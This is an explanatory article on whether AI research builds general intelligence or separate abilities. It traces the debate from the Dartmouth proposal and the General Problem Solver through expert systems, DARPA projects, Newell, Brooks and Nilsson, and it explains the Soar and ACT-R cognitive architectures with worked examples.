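# Is AI research building a general mind or only separate abilities?

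## What is the claim that AI research builds only fragments of a mind?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in a person. Human intelligence is general. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example that the same person can cook, read, argue, do mathematics and enjoy a film, and adds that AI researchers typically keep to a single domain. Because of this contrast, critics have long complained that AI researchers, especially academics, reproduce separate pieces of cognition, such as recognising faces, playing chess or translating, and that hardly anyone works on the integrated intelligence that a person has.

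Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The name took hold in the early 2000s among researchers who wanted the field to return to its original goal. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult but excludes bodily skills. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

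"Strong AI" has two meanings. In forecasting, it is an older name for AGI. The philosopher John Searle used it to mean a machine that really has a mind. A system could in principle be strong in the first sense without being strong in the second. The claim that AI research builds only fragments of a mind is about abilities, and it does not depend on whether any machine is conscious.

Much of the current debate is about language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. They often add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools such as a web search or a calculator, some form of memory, and repeated turns. Together, the model and harness can work as an agent, a system that pursues a goal by choosing a series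 of actions and observing their results.

Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, defines a benchmark as a collection of problems with their correct responses, and warns that a right answer does not reveal the method behind it. In one puzzle he discusses, two opposite corners are removed from a checkerboard, and the solver must determine whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. One program might try every arrangement. Another might use the fact that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the two missing squares are the same colour. Both programs would be marked correct for answering no, but only the colour argument would also settle the question for a larger board without a new search.

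### Aims, products and forecasts

The complaint runs three propositions together:

- On aims: most AI research targets narrow capabilities.
- On products: existing AI systems are fragments that do not form a whole mind.
- On forecasts: progress on fragments is therefore weak evidence that AGI is near.

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) describes narrow AI as the approach "practiced by almost everyone in the field". Voss and Jovanović partly blame incentives, since academics need to publish, companies need impressive demonstrations, and nearly everybody wants to beat existing benchmarks. They count work as aimed at AGI only if it forms an identified step in an overall plan for getting there. This excludes research on generative AI, even at a company that names AGI as its goal. More research would count if declared goals were enough. Voss and Jovanović also have a stake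 in the claim, because the paper recommends their own design.

*From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025), a review concerned with language models, sorted more than 2,024 publications and found about 1,025 that set out to improve capabilities in specific domains. That is about half, far from almost all. The other half need not be work on a whole mind, since a paper on fluid reasoning is broader than one on contract law but still concerns a single faculty, or broad component of cognition. *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead places the gap between the faculties, in the lack of "cross-over research" that combines, for example, machine learning with formal reasoning.

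The claim about products concerns the machines themselves, whatever their makers intended. Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025) make this claim in *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence*, writing that most current models specialise in one function and "lack the ability to coordinate multiple cognitive functions in a unified way". They support it by contrasting the designs of AI systems with the brain but report no test of coordination, so the passage is better read as a statement of the claim than as evidence for it.

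In *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ott (2019) writes that researchers notice something humans can do and then build a machine for that one ability. They develop computer vision because humans see, and language processing because humans talk. Each subfield has its own datasets and contests, some of them over half a percentage point of accuracy. As Ott understands it, the plan is to master the parts and combine them later, but he doubts that this will produce a whole mind. His description was fair for much of machine learning in 2019, but it is harder to apply to a single network that handles language, code and images.

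The usual source for the proposition about forecasts is Mitchell (2021), *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She lists as a fallacy the assumption that "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence", and cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such reasoning to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards the moon. Her examples of supposed first steps include GPT-3, an ancestor of the models now in dispute, which is one reason to re-examine the point. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) presents a more careful version of the claim. It proposes judging any claimed advance against the full set of things general intelligence needs, and describes its own list of them as provisional.

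One of these propositions can be true while the other is false. If ninety-nine laboratories in a hundred work on single tasks while the last one trains a system that does them all, the proposition about aims is true and the proposition about products is false. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* mentions prominent computer scientists who hold that language models have already reached AGI. In the same article, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, points out that many narrow goals, such as game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence. Work with narrow aims may therefore contribute to a general system that nobody in the subfield intended. Work that aims at a whole mind can also produce separate parts. Designers of cognitive architectures, which are fixed plans of a mind's faculties and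 how they interact, have this aim, but Voss and Jovanović, who favour the approach, admit that such projects are commonly too modular.

The claim about products can also be true while the claim about forecasts is false. Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5, a 2025 model, earned 57 points, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, which looks like a fragment of a mind. Yet Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, does not conclude that AGI is remote. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that ordinary research and engineering can close most of the remaining gap. Khoja personally gives a 50% chance of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He may be wrong, but his position is coherent, because a system that lacks an essential ability may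 still be close to gaining it.

### What "cohesive" can mean

Whether GPT-5 is only a fragment of a mind depends on what counts as a whole mind. Critics who say machine intelligence lacks the cohesion of human intelligence may mean any of five properties by "cohesion".

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, offers one way to describe this range. It lists eight basic faculties (perception, generating outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, and the executive functions that govern planning and self-control) and two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition.

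A system is balanced if it has no crippling weakness in any faculty. One that is far above people in some areas and far below them in others has a jagged profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes balance central to general intelligence, which it defines as "coherent sufficiency" across domains. Hendrycks and colleagues agree in substance, although their total score is a plain sum. They warn that a system could score 90 with no ability to store memories and would still be badly impaired. People are uneven as well. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that abilities can conflict, and that young children learn fast and flexibly but plan poorly. So a standard of balance can reasonably require a minimum level in every faculty, but hardly the same level in all of them. Burnell and colleagues suggest comparing a system, separately for each faculty, with the median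 of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

Integration means that one faculty uses another's results. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate how far their ten abilities depend on one another with the example of a film, which a viewer can follow only by combining hearing, sight and working memory. A system that scores well on hearing and sight separately may still be unable to follow the film. Amiri Golilarz and colleagues argue that current systems lack this integration because their memory does not shape reasoning as it happens.

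An agent has continuity if it carries what it learned on Monday into Tuesday's work. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or from the material in their immediate input. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "amnesia". In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) writes that many models rely on very long inputs or outside retrieval to "fake persistence", and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent.

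Likeness to human thinking is the most contested of the five. Voss and Jovanović want machines that learn and reason "similar to the way humans do". Ott leans the same way when he objects that the brain plans without a graph and searches without a tree, using much the same circuitry for everything. Others do not require this likeness. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls the imitation of humans far too limited a goal, and Burnell and colleagues deliberately assess what a system accomplishes and ignore how. Even Roitblat, who thinks current models cannot become AGI, asks only that a general system cover the full range of human problems. Likeness is therefore a poor test of whether AI is fragmentary. Proving that a model multiplies differently from a child does not show that it lacks breadth, balance, integration or continuity.

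### A phone, a router and a language model

Three simple cases distinguish these properties: a phone with ten unrelated apps, a router program that sends each request to one of several specialist models, and a single language model with a harness and tools.

| | Ten unrelated apps | Router with specialists | One language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Ten tasks | As many fields as there are specialists | Very wide |
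| Balance | Depends on the apps | Depends on the weakest specialist | Jagged |
| Integration | None | None, unless specialists exchange results | Substantial within a task |
| Continuity | Separate records in each app | None, unless they share a record | Mostly whatever the harness stores |
| Likeness | None | Slight | Disputed |

The phone's owner integrates its apps herself, for example by reading a train time in one and typing it into the calendar in another. Hendrycks and colleagues leave commercial value out of their definition because a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. The phone also illustrates a problem with scoring abilities one at a time. Suppose it had ten apps, each as good as an educated adult at exactly one of the ten abilities. If every test isolated its ability perfectly, the phone would score 100 points without containing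 a mind. In practice it would score lower, because many of the tests draw on several abilities at once and the phone would fail those.

The router looks more unified, since the user sees one text box. But if a user asks whether a late fee in a contract is lawful and how much it comes to after ninety days, the router must send the question to either the legal specialist or the arithmetic one. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes a society of specialists as a substitute for one giant model, and sets conditions that a bare router does not meet. The specialists must together cover enough domains, pass structured information between them, and have some way to resolve conflicts. A society that did all this might, on the paper's account, have many of the useful properties of AGI. Having separate parts does not in itself rule out a general mind, because integration depends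 more on the exchange between the parts than on their number. Burnell and colleagues point out that the human brain also has modules with different functions, although they interconnect.

A language model with tools can handle the contract question in one run. It reads the clause, searches for the relevant law, sends the arithmetic to a calculator and uses both results in its answer. This case shows much stronger integration than the other two, so the description of AI as a box of disconnected parts fits it badly. Its weaknesses are in balance and continuity. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a deficit. For example, it uses a very long input in place of long-term memory, or a web search in place of reliable recall, and so seems more general than it is.

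How much this matters depends on what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the model and harness are increasingly hard to separate and people use them together. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then varies with the software around it, and that a test of historical memory becomes a test of search when the system can look up the answer. If the harness keeps a file of notes and feeds it back to the model each morning, the system judged as a whole has a memory, whereas for Reynolds it only imitates one. Longer tasks offer a way to compare the two views, because Hendrycks and colleagues make the testable prediction that long inputs will not adequately substitute for memory on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

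## Why did AI research divide intelligence into separate problems?

The founders of AI wanted to simulate the whole of intelligence, but they described it aspect by aspect. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people and two months to work on intelligence at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", once someone had described it precisely enough. The four proposers then listed seven topics: the programming of computers, the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, the efficiency of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity.

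The list is an odd way to divide up a mind. Language and abstraction are abilities, neuron networks are a possible mechanism, and the efficiency of calculations is a question in mathematics. The list mentions perception only as a source of data for abstractions and omits bodily action entirely, and no topic concerns how the others would fit together. The proposers hoped for a significant advance on "one or more" of the problems, so one such advance would have counted as success.

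Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had both come to Dartmouth, soon tried to achieve generality directly. In the late 1950s, they wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) with the programmer Cliff Shaw. GPS compared the present state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it could not yet apply the operation, it set a new goal of making that possible. Newell and Simon gave the example of a parent who must get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car reduces. But the car needs a new battery and a repair shop has batteries, so the problem is now how to reach the repair shop.

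By the end of the 1960s, GPS had worked on eleven kinds of problem, including proofs in logic, integration in calculus and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. A person first had to translate each problem into objects, operations and a table of differences, and finding a good translation often takes most of the effort of solving a problem. The search procedure was general, but people had to supply the knowledge for each task separately. Large problems also had far too many paths for the search to try.

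### Why specialised programs won

Programs given detailed knowledge of one field produced more practical results than GPS had. DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory readings. MYCIN, also from Stanford, recommended antibiotics. In a blind comparison from 1979, outside specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis acceptable, a higher share than for any of the five Stanford faculty members who treated the same cases on paper. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) describes a major shift that followed, from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which are competent only in a particular area of expertise.

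AI research can be divided by task or by function. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, distinguished the tasks that AI systems perform, such as playing games or diagnosing illness, from the functions an intelligent system needs, such as representing knowledge, recognising things and solving problems. He wrote that AI proceeds largely by taking on one task after another, crudely at first and then with refinements. The Dartmouth list mostly divides the field by function, while MYCIN is an example of dividing it by task. A program for one task must still combine several functions, but only as far as that task demands, and its designer can decide in advance how they fit together.

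A fixed task also makes results comparable. A reader can understand MYCIN's 65% without having seen the program, whereas researchers had no agreed way to score progress on intelligence in general. This advantage probably did more to reinforce the division than to start it. Cohen and Howe were still trying to persuade their colleagues in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research* (1988) that evaluation lets a community understand existing methods and build on them. Shared tests spread from about that time, beginning with speech recognition, where rival teams transcribed the same recordings and counted their errors.

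Funders also pushed researchers towards separate problems, though less steadily than is usually said. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the Science Research Council in 1973. He saw promise in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but attacked the work meant to connect the two, above all the building of robots. In the United States, most of the money came from the military's research agency, DARPA. Three of its former managers, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), argue in *DARPA's Impact on AI* that scientists drift into specialities if left alone, and that it usually takes a sponsor with a large challenge and a large budget to make them integrate their work. On this account, DARPA was the main force for integration, but withdrew support each time the results disappointed it.

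DARPA's first large attempt was Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey combined a camera, a planner and a parser for simple English commands, and it pushed boxes around a few rooms, usually following plans of six steps. When the funding ended, DARPA stayed interested in the reasoning but dropped the robot hardware. Some parts of Shakey outlasted the project, including the A* algorithm, which the team invented to find the robot's shortest route and which programmers still use.

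Fashion and exclusion, as well as money and measurement, helped divide the field. Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, argues that each time researchers' extravagant predictions failed, people wrongly concluded that the field had been using the wrong tools. Waves of fashion for neural networks, evolutionary methods or simple reactive robots then produced factions that knew little of each other's work. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, admits that the young field also vigorously excluded "pretenders", including pattern recognition, neural networks and even probability theory, three areas on which modern AI is largely built.

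### What dividing achieved

The argument for dividing intelligence into separate problems is that a hard problem is easier to solve in parts, and specialists can test each part. Self-driving vehicles are the best historical evidence for this. In 1984 DARPA started the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which combined perception, reasoning, steering and a map of the terrain. By 1988 it could cross open country at 5 km/h and complete about three quarters of its test runs. Its main weakness was in one component, the image processing, which wasn't fast or accurate enough. DARPA cancelled the project that year, and for the next 15 years researchers worked on sensing, planning and machine learning separately. DARPA then offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross the desert. In 2004 none of the fifteen finalists got farther than nine miles along a 142-mile course. Eighteen months later Stanley,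 a car from Stanford University, won a 132-mile race that several others also finished.

Integration failed while the parts were poor and succeeded after specialists had improved them. The comparison is loose, because computers also became much faster over the same years and the prize led teams to combine their parts. Stanley was also still narrow AI, since its parts worked together closely but could only drive.

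A DARPA project for fighter aircraft, the Pilot's Associate, gives evidence for both sides. In the 1980s a team at Lockheed built five expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules, to assess the situation, monitor the aircraft and plan tactics. Although the engineers had carefully checked that the five could communicate, each followed its own strategy once they were connected, and the pilot received conflicting advice. The team fixed this with a shared graph of plans and goals, which every system could use to check what the pilot was trying to do. But nobody had a general method for recognising a manoeuvre and projecting its geometry, and integration could not supply one. Partly for that reason, the system never reached pilots.

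### Newell and the game of twenty questions

Newell had described a similar failure to add up in psychology long before Lockheed ran into it. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972) is his commentary on a symposium of experimental psychologists, printed in the proceedings a year later. He repeatedly praised the papers but worried about where another thirty years of equally good ones would lead. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered, each with its own flurry of experiments, and 24 either-or questions they were using to explain them, such as nature versus nurture or serial versus parallel processing. Each yes-or-no answer in the parlour game narrows the possibilities, but he thought psychology's questions were never settled. For example, people who hear a different list in each ear find it easier to report one list and then the other than to report the items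 in pairs. Psychologists had studied that finding for eighteen years and written some hundreds of papers about it, and yet another explanation appeared in *Science* as he was preparing his remarks.

Newell's explanation is that people can do the same task by quite different methods, depending on their goals and on small details of the task. To predict what someone will do, an experimenter needs to know the method. Working out which methods are possible requires knowing what Newell calls the control structure, the part of a system that decides which operation happens next. He gives programming languages as an example. Someone who knows that a language can add, store and print can't predict what a program will do without also knowing the rules for order, repetition and conditions. Psychologists had been measuring memories and basic operations one at a time and inventing a new control structure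 for each experiment, so a critic could always think of another method that fitted the data.

Newell offered three remedies and said they could be combined:

- Build complete models, programs that actually carry out the experimental task, control structure included.
- Take one complex task, such as chess, and explain all of it, so that every study has to agree with the others.
- Write a single program that performs many small tasks, taking the instructions for each as a human subject would. A standard intelligence test could serve as the collection of tasks.

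Newell accepted studying parts, but he objected to dividing a problem before anyone had said what whole the parts belonged to. One of his examples is Donald Dansereau's doctoral thesis on how people multiply numbers like 17 and 638 in their heads. Dansereau first built a model of the whole process, with half a dozen unknown quantities such as the time taken to move a number in memory. He measured these in separate small experiments and then used them to predict performance on the full task. He could combine the results because the model already specified how the quantities fit together.

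The argument seems to fit AI as well, with benchmarks in place of phenomena, but Newell did not apply it there. He wrote that AI had "the ingredients of accumulation", because new programs did everything their predecessors had done and more. He was surely right about single tasks. But a better language program and a better robot can each improve on the last one without anyone connecting them, which is much the same complaint he made about psychology. Newell himself chose to work on a single program for many tasks. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he worked on his version, Soar, until he died in 1992, the same year he had picked in the paper for psychology to have found "the essential structure of the mind".

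### Brooks's complete creatures

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the usual division of intelligence into perception, planning, learning and action was the wrong one. Researchers who work only on planning have to assume that perception will supply a tidy description of the world. A programmer might tell the planner that a chair is a thing one can sit or stand on. But a camera sees colours, shadows and many irrelevant details, and Brooks thought that deciding which of these matter was the hard part of intelligence. Because the programmer has already done this by hand, the planner seems more intelligent than it is.

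Brooks wanted researchers to build complete creatures from the beginning, however simple. A creature had to respond promptly to a changing environment, keep working when small things changed unexpectedly, pursue more than one goal, and have something to do in the world. He divided the work by activity. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, a second made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensing to movement, so the robot was complete and working with only the lowest layer, and engineers could test it in a real office before adding the next.

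Brooks supported the strategy by pointing out that evolution took billions of years to produce insects and comparatively little time to get from insects to writing. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move and react. His robots could do simple physical tasks. One of them, Herbert, collected empty drink cans around the laboratory, and iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, later sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. But nobody got from such robots to language by adding layers, and Brooks had asked how many layers a designer could stack before their interactions became unmanageable. Language models have since learned to write fluent prose without first learning to move and react. This is strong evidence against his inference from evolution, but it barely weakens his warning that people who test a component in isolation may be doing the hard part of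 its work themselves.

### Nilsson's employment test and Brachman's address

Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, was less hostile to specialisation than Brooks. In *Eye on the Prize* he claimed that AI was about to turn back towards general, humanlike competence, and that general programs would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. On that view, the years spent on specialised programs were not wasted, because they had produced those tools. The turn came later than he expected, and most of the celebrated advances were still specialised for well over a decade. His description of the design was more accurate, since a language model that sends its arithmetic to a calculator is at least close to the arrangement he had in mind.

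Ten years later, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nilsson proposed the employment test, which measures progress towards the goal by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes his reasoning that machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things humans do, including the jobs people hold. Nilsson's sample jobs in a set of lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. Together, these jobs require social skill, judgement, abstract reasoning and a body.

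A thousand unconnected programs, one for each job, could pass Nilsson's test. Nilsson saw this and argued instead for a single "educable" system with a modest set of built-in abilities, which people could teach any job as they teach a new employee. The test spread further than this proposal. When AGI researchers later tried to agree on a common roadmap, they thought a detailed measure of general intelligence was practically impossible and settled for the jobs in Nilsson's test as a pragmatic goal.

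Ronald Brachman, addressing the field as president of its American association, the AAAI, was more alarmed. In *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, Brachman (2006) discusses the common view that a once unified field had become "a loosely connected set of distinct specialty areas". He saw a danger beyond poor communication, because if intelligent behaviour comes from components working together, none of them intelligent alone, then a field made only of specialities has nowhere to study the thing it was founded to explain. *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1996 survey by Doyle and others, supports his concern. It divides AI into ten areas and places the building of integrated architectures inside the ninth, cognitive modelling, so even integration had become a speciality.

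Brachman wanted research on architecture, large integrated projects and grand challenges. He had been able to pursue some of this at DARPA, where he ran the office that launched a programme on cognitive systems in 2002. The programme's Personalized Assistant that Learns project involved more than a hundred university researchers and students. Brachman, Gunning and Burke, who are judging their own work, credit it with producing Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Siri combined speech recognition, language understanding and online services in one product, but at launch it handled a limited range of requests and could not learn new tasks. DARPA's Command Post of the Future had narrowed in a similar way in the 1990s. It began with modules for reasoning, planning and speech, but by the time the Army adopted it, the developers had cut it down to a shared visual display. A customer with a particular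 need has little reason to pay for more general abilities.

Others in the mainstream shared Brachman's concern. In 2006, *AI Magazine* published a special issue (Vol. 27, No. 2) on reaching human-level intelligence through integrated systems. But by then, people who wanted to work almost entirely on human-level intelligence were organizing separately.

### A separate field for general intelligence

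The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in a paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud on military technology, but few people noticed. It caught on after Shane Legg suggested it to a former colleague, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was looking for a book title in the early 2000s. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2007. They welcomed the conference workshops on "human-level intelligence" that mainstream researchers had begun to hold, which they saw as a challenge to the "overwhelming dominance of narrow-AI". But they disliked the term "human-level intelligence" because people's abilities are so uneven that a human level is hard to define.

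Goertzel and his colleagues held a first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a first full conference in Memphis in 2008, which has met regularly since. Goertzel later suggested a test in the same spirit, in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes as people do and earns a degree. The meetings gave researchers who aimed at whole minds a place to publish, which is more or less what Brachman had said the field lacked. They did little to change other AI research, and AGI became another small community with its own conference.

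In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. The company's stated mission was to "solve intelligence". Unlike the workshops, it had investors, and Google bought it in 2014. Its first famous result, published in 2015, was a learning program that played 49 Atari video games using only the pixels on the screen and the score. The researchers used the same design and settings for every game, but they trained a new network on each, so the network that learned to play *Breakout* had learned nothing about *Pong*. As with GPS half a century earlier, the method was general, but each finished system did only one task.

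## How have researchers tried to design a complete mind?

Researchers who build cognitive architectures design the whole system first, to avoid ending up with a separate player for every game, as DeepMind did. They decide which kinds of memory a mind has, how perception and action connect to them, and what mechanism picks the next step, so that only the knowledge has to change from task to task. Newell asked psychologists for something similar in 1973. The two oldest and most widely used architectures are Soar and ACT-R.

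### Soar builds a tower

Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar in the early 1980s. According to the *Introduction* to its current manual, the developers want Soar to support the full range of tasks an intelligent agent might face, from routine ones to open-ended problems.

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a short-term working memory, which holds the current situation and goals as symbols, and three long-term memories. Procedural memory holds if-then rules, semantic memory holds facts, and episodic memory stores a snapshot of the situation after every decision. A slightly extended version of one of Laird's examples, a program that builds a tower of blocks, shows how the parts interact.

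Suppose a red, a green and a blue block stand on a table, and the goal is to have red on green and green on blue. Soar's decision cycle begins with input, when perception records in working memory that each block is on the table and has nothing on top of it.

Rules that match the contents of working memory now fire in parallel. One rule proposes moving any clear block onto any other clear block. It matches in six ways, so it creates six possible actions, called operators. Another rule rejects every move that would put a block in a position that doesn't match the goal. This leaves two operators, one that moves the red block onto the green block and one that moves the green block onto the blue block.

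A fixed procedure then tries to choose between the two moves. The goal requires both, and no rule says which should come first, so Soar has reached an impasse. Laird remarks that many AI systems would choose at random here or stop. Soar instead creates a subgoal, which he calls a substate, to settle the choice. The same decision cycle runs inside it on imagined moves. If red goes onto green first, green is covered and can't move onto blue until red comes off. If green goes onto blue first, red can then go onto green to finish the tower. The substate therefore produces a preference for moving green first. This resolves the impasse, so Soar deletes the substate, and another rule sends the command to the robot's arm.

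Soar also learns from the episode through a process called chunking. It traces the preference back to the facts in the original situation that the reasoning relied on, and turns them into the conditions of a new rule. The rule might be to prefer moving Y first when the goal is to have X on Y and Y on Z, all three are clear, and both moves are possible. The rule omits the colours because the reasoning didn't depend on them. The next time Soar meets such a problem, the rule fires at once and no impasse occurs.

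The same mechanism covers other gaps in knowledge. If a robot has chosen to fetch something but has no rule for fetching, the impasse leads it to find the object, go to it, pick it up and come back, and each step may need its own substate. Soar therefore plans through its ordinary cycle when it reaches an impasse, without a separate planner. It is strongly integrated, since a memory, a mental image or a simulated move can all contribute to the same decision. But chunking only preserves conclusions that the existing rules could reach, so the robot could learn from imagining moves only after somebody had given it rules for imagining them.

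### ACT-R and a fading memory

ACT-R comes from psychology, and its designers want it to reproduce human thinking, including its delays and mistakes. In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004) complain that specialisation has left psychologists picturing the mind as "a disconnected set of mental specialties", and they offer ACT-R as an account of how the specialties fit together.

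ACT-R divides the mind into modules. One handles vision, another moves the hands, another keeps track of the goal, and a declarative module retrieves facts. The modules work in parallel, and each has a buffer that can hold one item at a time for the rest of the system to read. Rules called productions respond only to what is in the buffers. About every 50 milliseconds, one production fires and changes the buffers' contents.

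To add 3 and 4, ACT-R might begin with the problem in its goal buffer. A production matches the problem and requests a fact about 3 + 4. The declarative module puts "3 + 4 = 7" in its buffer, and a second production matches that fact and makes the hands type 7. If several productions match at once, ACT-R scores each by estimating how likely it is to achieve the goal and how long it will take, adds random noise, and fires the one with the highest score.

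Retrieval can fail. Every fact has an activation, which reflects how useful it has been and how relevant it is now. The part that depends on past use is called the base-level activation:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Each t is the time since one use of the fact, and d is the rate of decay, which modellers usually set to 0.5. At that value, each use contributes one divided by the square root of t. Recent uses count for more, and every additional use raises the total.

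Suppose a hotel guest has used a new door code twice, 400 and 100 seconds ago. The two uses contribute 0.05 and 0.1, so the activation is the natural logarithm of 0.15, or about −1.90. If she doesn't use the code for another hour, the two uses will be 4,000 and 3,700 seconds old, and the activation will fall to −3.43. After a full day without use, it will be −4.99.

Two more equations turn activation into behaviour. The chance of retrieval is 1/(1 + e^(−(B−τ)/s)), where τ is a threshold and s, typically 0.4, is the amount of noise. The time a successful retrieval takes is F × e^(−B), where Anderson and colleagues found that F is roughly 0.35 × e^τ across models. The threshold varies from model to model. With −3 as an illustrative value, and ignoring any help from the context, the code fades like this:

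| | Activation | Chance of recall | Time if recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | −1.90 | 94% | 0.12 seconds |
| After an hour without use | −3.43 | 25% | 0.54 seconds |
| After a day without use | −4.99 | Under 1% | 2.6 seconds |

A memory loses about as much activation in the first hour as in the next 23, so forgetting is fast at first and then slows. It may slow even more than the equation implies. Anderson (1999) fit such an equation to a set of data on practice and forgetting, but only after assuming that psychological time passes more slowly once the experimental session ends. A day on the clock would then count as less than a day in the equation, and the memory would be easier to recall.

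### The Common Model

Soar and ACT-R started with different purposes but became similar. In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, one of ACT-R's developers, proposed a Standard Model of the Mind, which they later renamed the Common Model of Cognition. They wanted researchers to have a shared outline of the mind to test and correct together.

Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, outlines a design for a mind with five parts: perception, action, working memory, procedural memory and declarative memory. The parts run independently and communicate through working memory, except for a direct link between perception and action. On each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in a person, procedural memory selects one internal action. That action can start a memory retrieval, a movement, a change in perception or another step of thought. Language, planning and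 thinking about one's own thinking have no separate modules because they are supposed to arise from long sequences of these cycles.

The model is fairly specific about how its parts connect, but it leaves important disagreements open. ACT-R's working memory consists only of its buffers, which helps it imitate human limits, while Soar's can grow without limit, which helps engineers build capable agents. The consensus is also narrower than the name suggests. It drew on Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, a later architecture by Rosenbloom, so the people who agreed had worked with Newell or on one another's systems. Their agreement shows that a research tradition had settled on a design, which is weaker evidence for the design than independent agreement would be.

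### What forty years produced

In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that about three hundred cognitive architectures existed. They studied 84 that ran as software and, with some exceptions for recent projects, had practical applications and several peer-reviewed papers. Of these, 49 were still active. Only a few, including Soar and ACT-R, explicitly aimed at AGI. Some of the others focused on one ability, such as attention or emotion, and a few were built for a single task, such as inspecting surfaces or composing music.

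Researchers had put most of their effort into memory, learning, reasoning and choosing actions, and perception was weaker. Almost half of the architectures had no vision, and many of those that did received ready-made descriptions of objects instead of camera images. About a third of all the architectures could monitor their own reasoning to some extent, and only seven showed what the reviewers counted as creativity. Hardly any could model what another person believed. Kotseruba and Tsotsos concluded that no system came close to supporting even the restricted set of abilities they had examined, which left out much of human cognition.

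The reviewers also found more than 900 projects built with these architectures. Over a third reproduced psychological experiments, and nearly a quarter were in robotics. Many of the robots looked for a red ball or a drinks can under controlled conditions, and one conversational system talked about the colours and shapes of objects on a table. With few exceptions, each new task needed its own model, settings or body of knowledge. The most notable exception, an architecture called SPA, could switch between eight unrelated tasks. A list of everything an architecture has done can therefore be misleading, because usually no single program could do it all.

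Software assistants built on general plans for a mind also repeatedly ended up doing specialised jobs. *User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (Gidey, Hillmann and colleagues, 2023) started with about 190 works and examined a small selection of bots that acted for people or worked as a human user would. One of the better ones, IDA, had an architecture based on global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, and its job was to find new postings for US Navy sailors by email. Others managed calendars or the energy use of buildings.

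### Why integration by design stalled

The greatest difficulty was supplying the knowledge. TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft in the 1990s, needed more than 8,000 rules, and in 2022 it was still one of the two largest Soar systems anyone had built. It could fly all the tactical missions of American fixed-wing aircraft and change its plans in flight. But its rules would have been of little use to a kitchen robot, for which a programmer would have had to write new ones.

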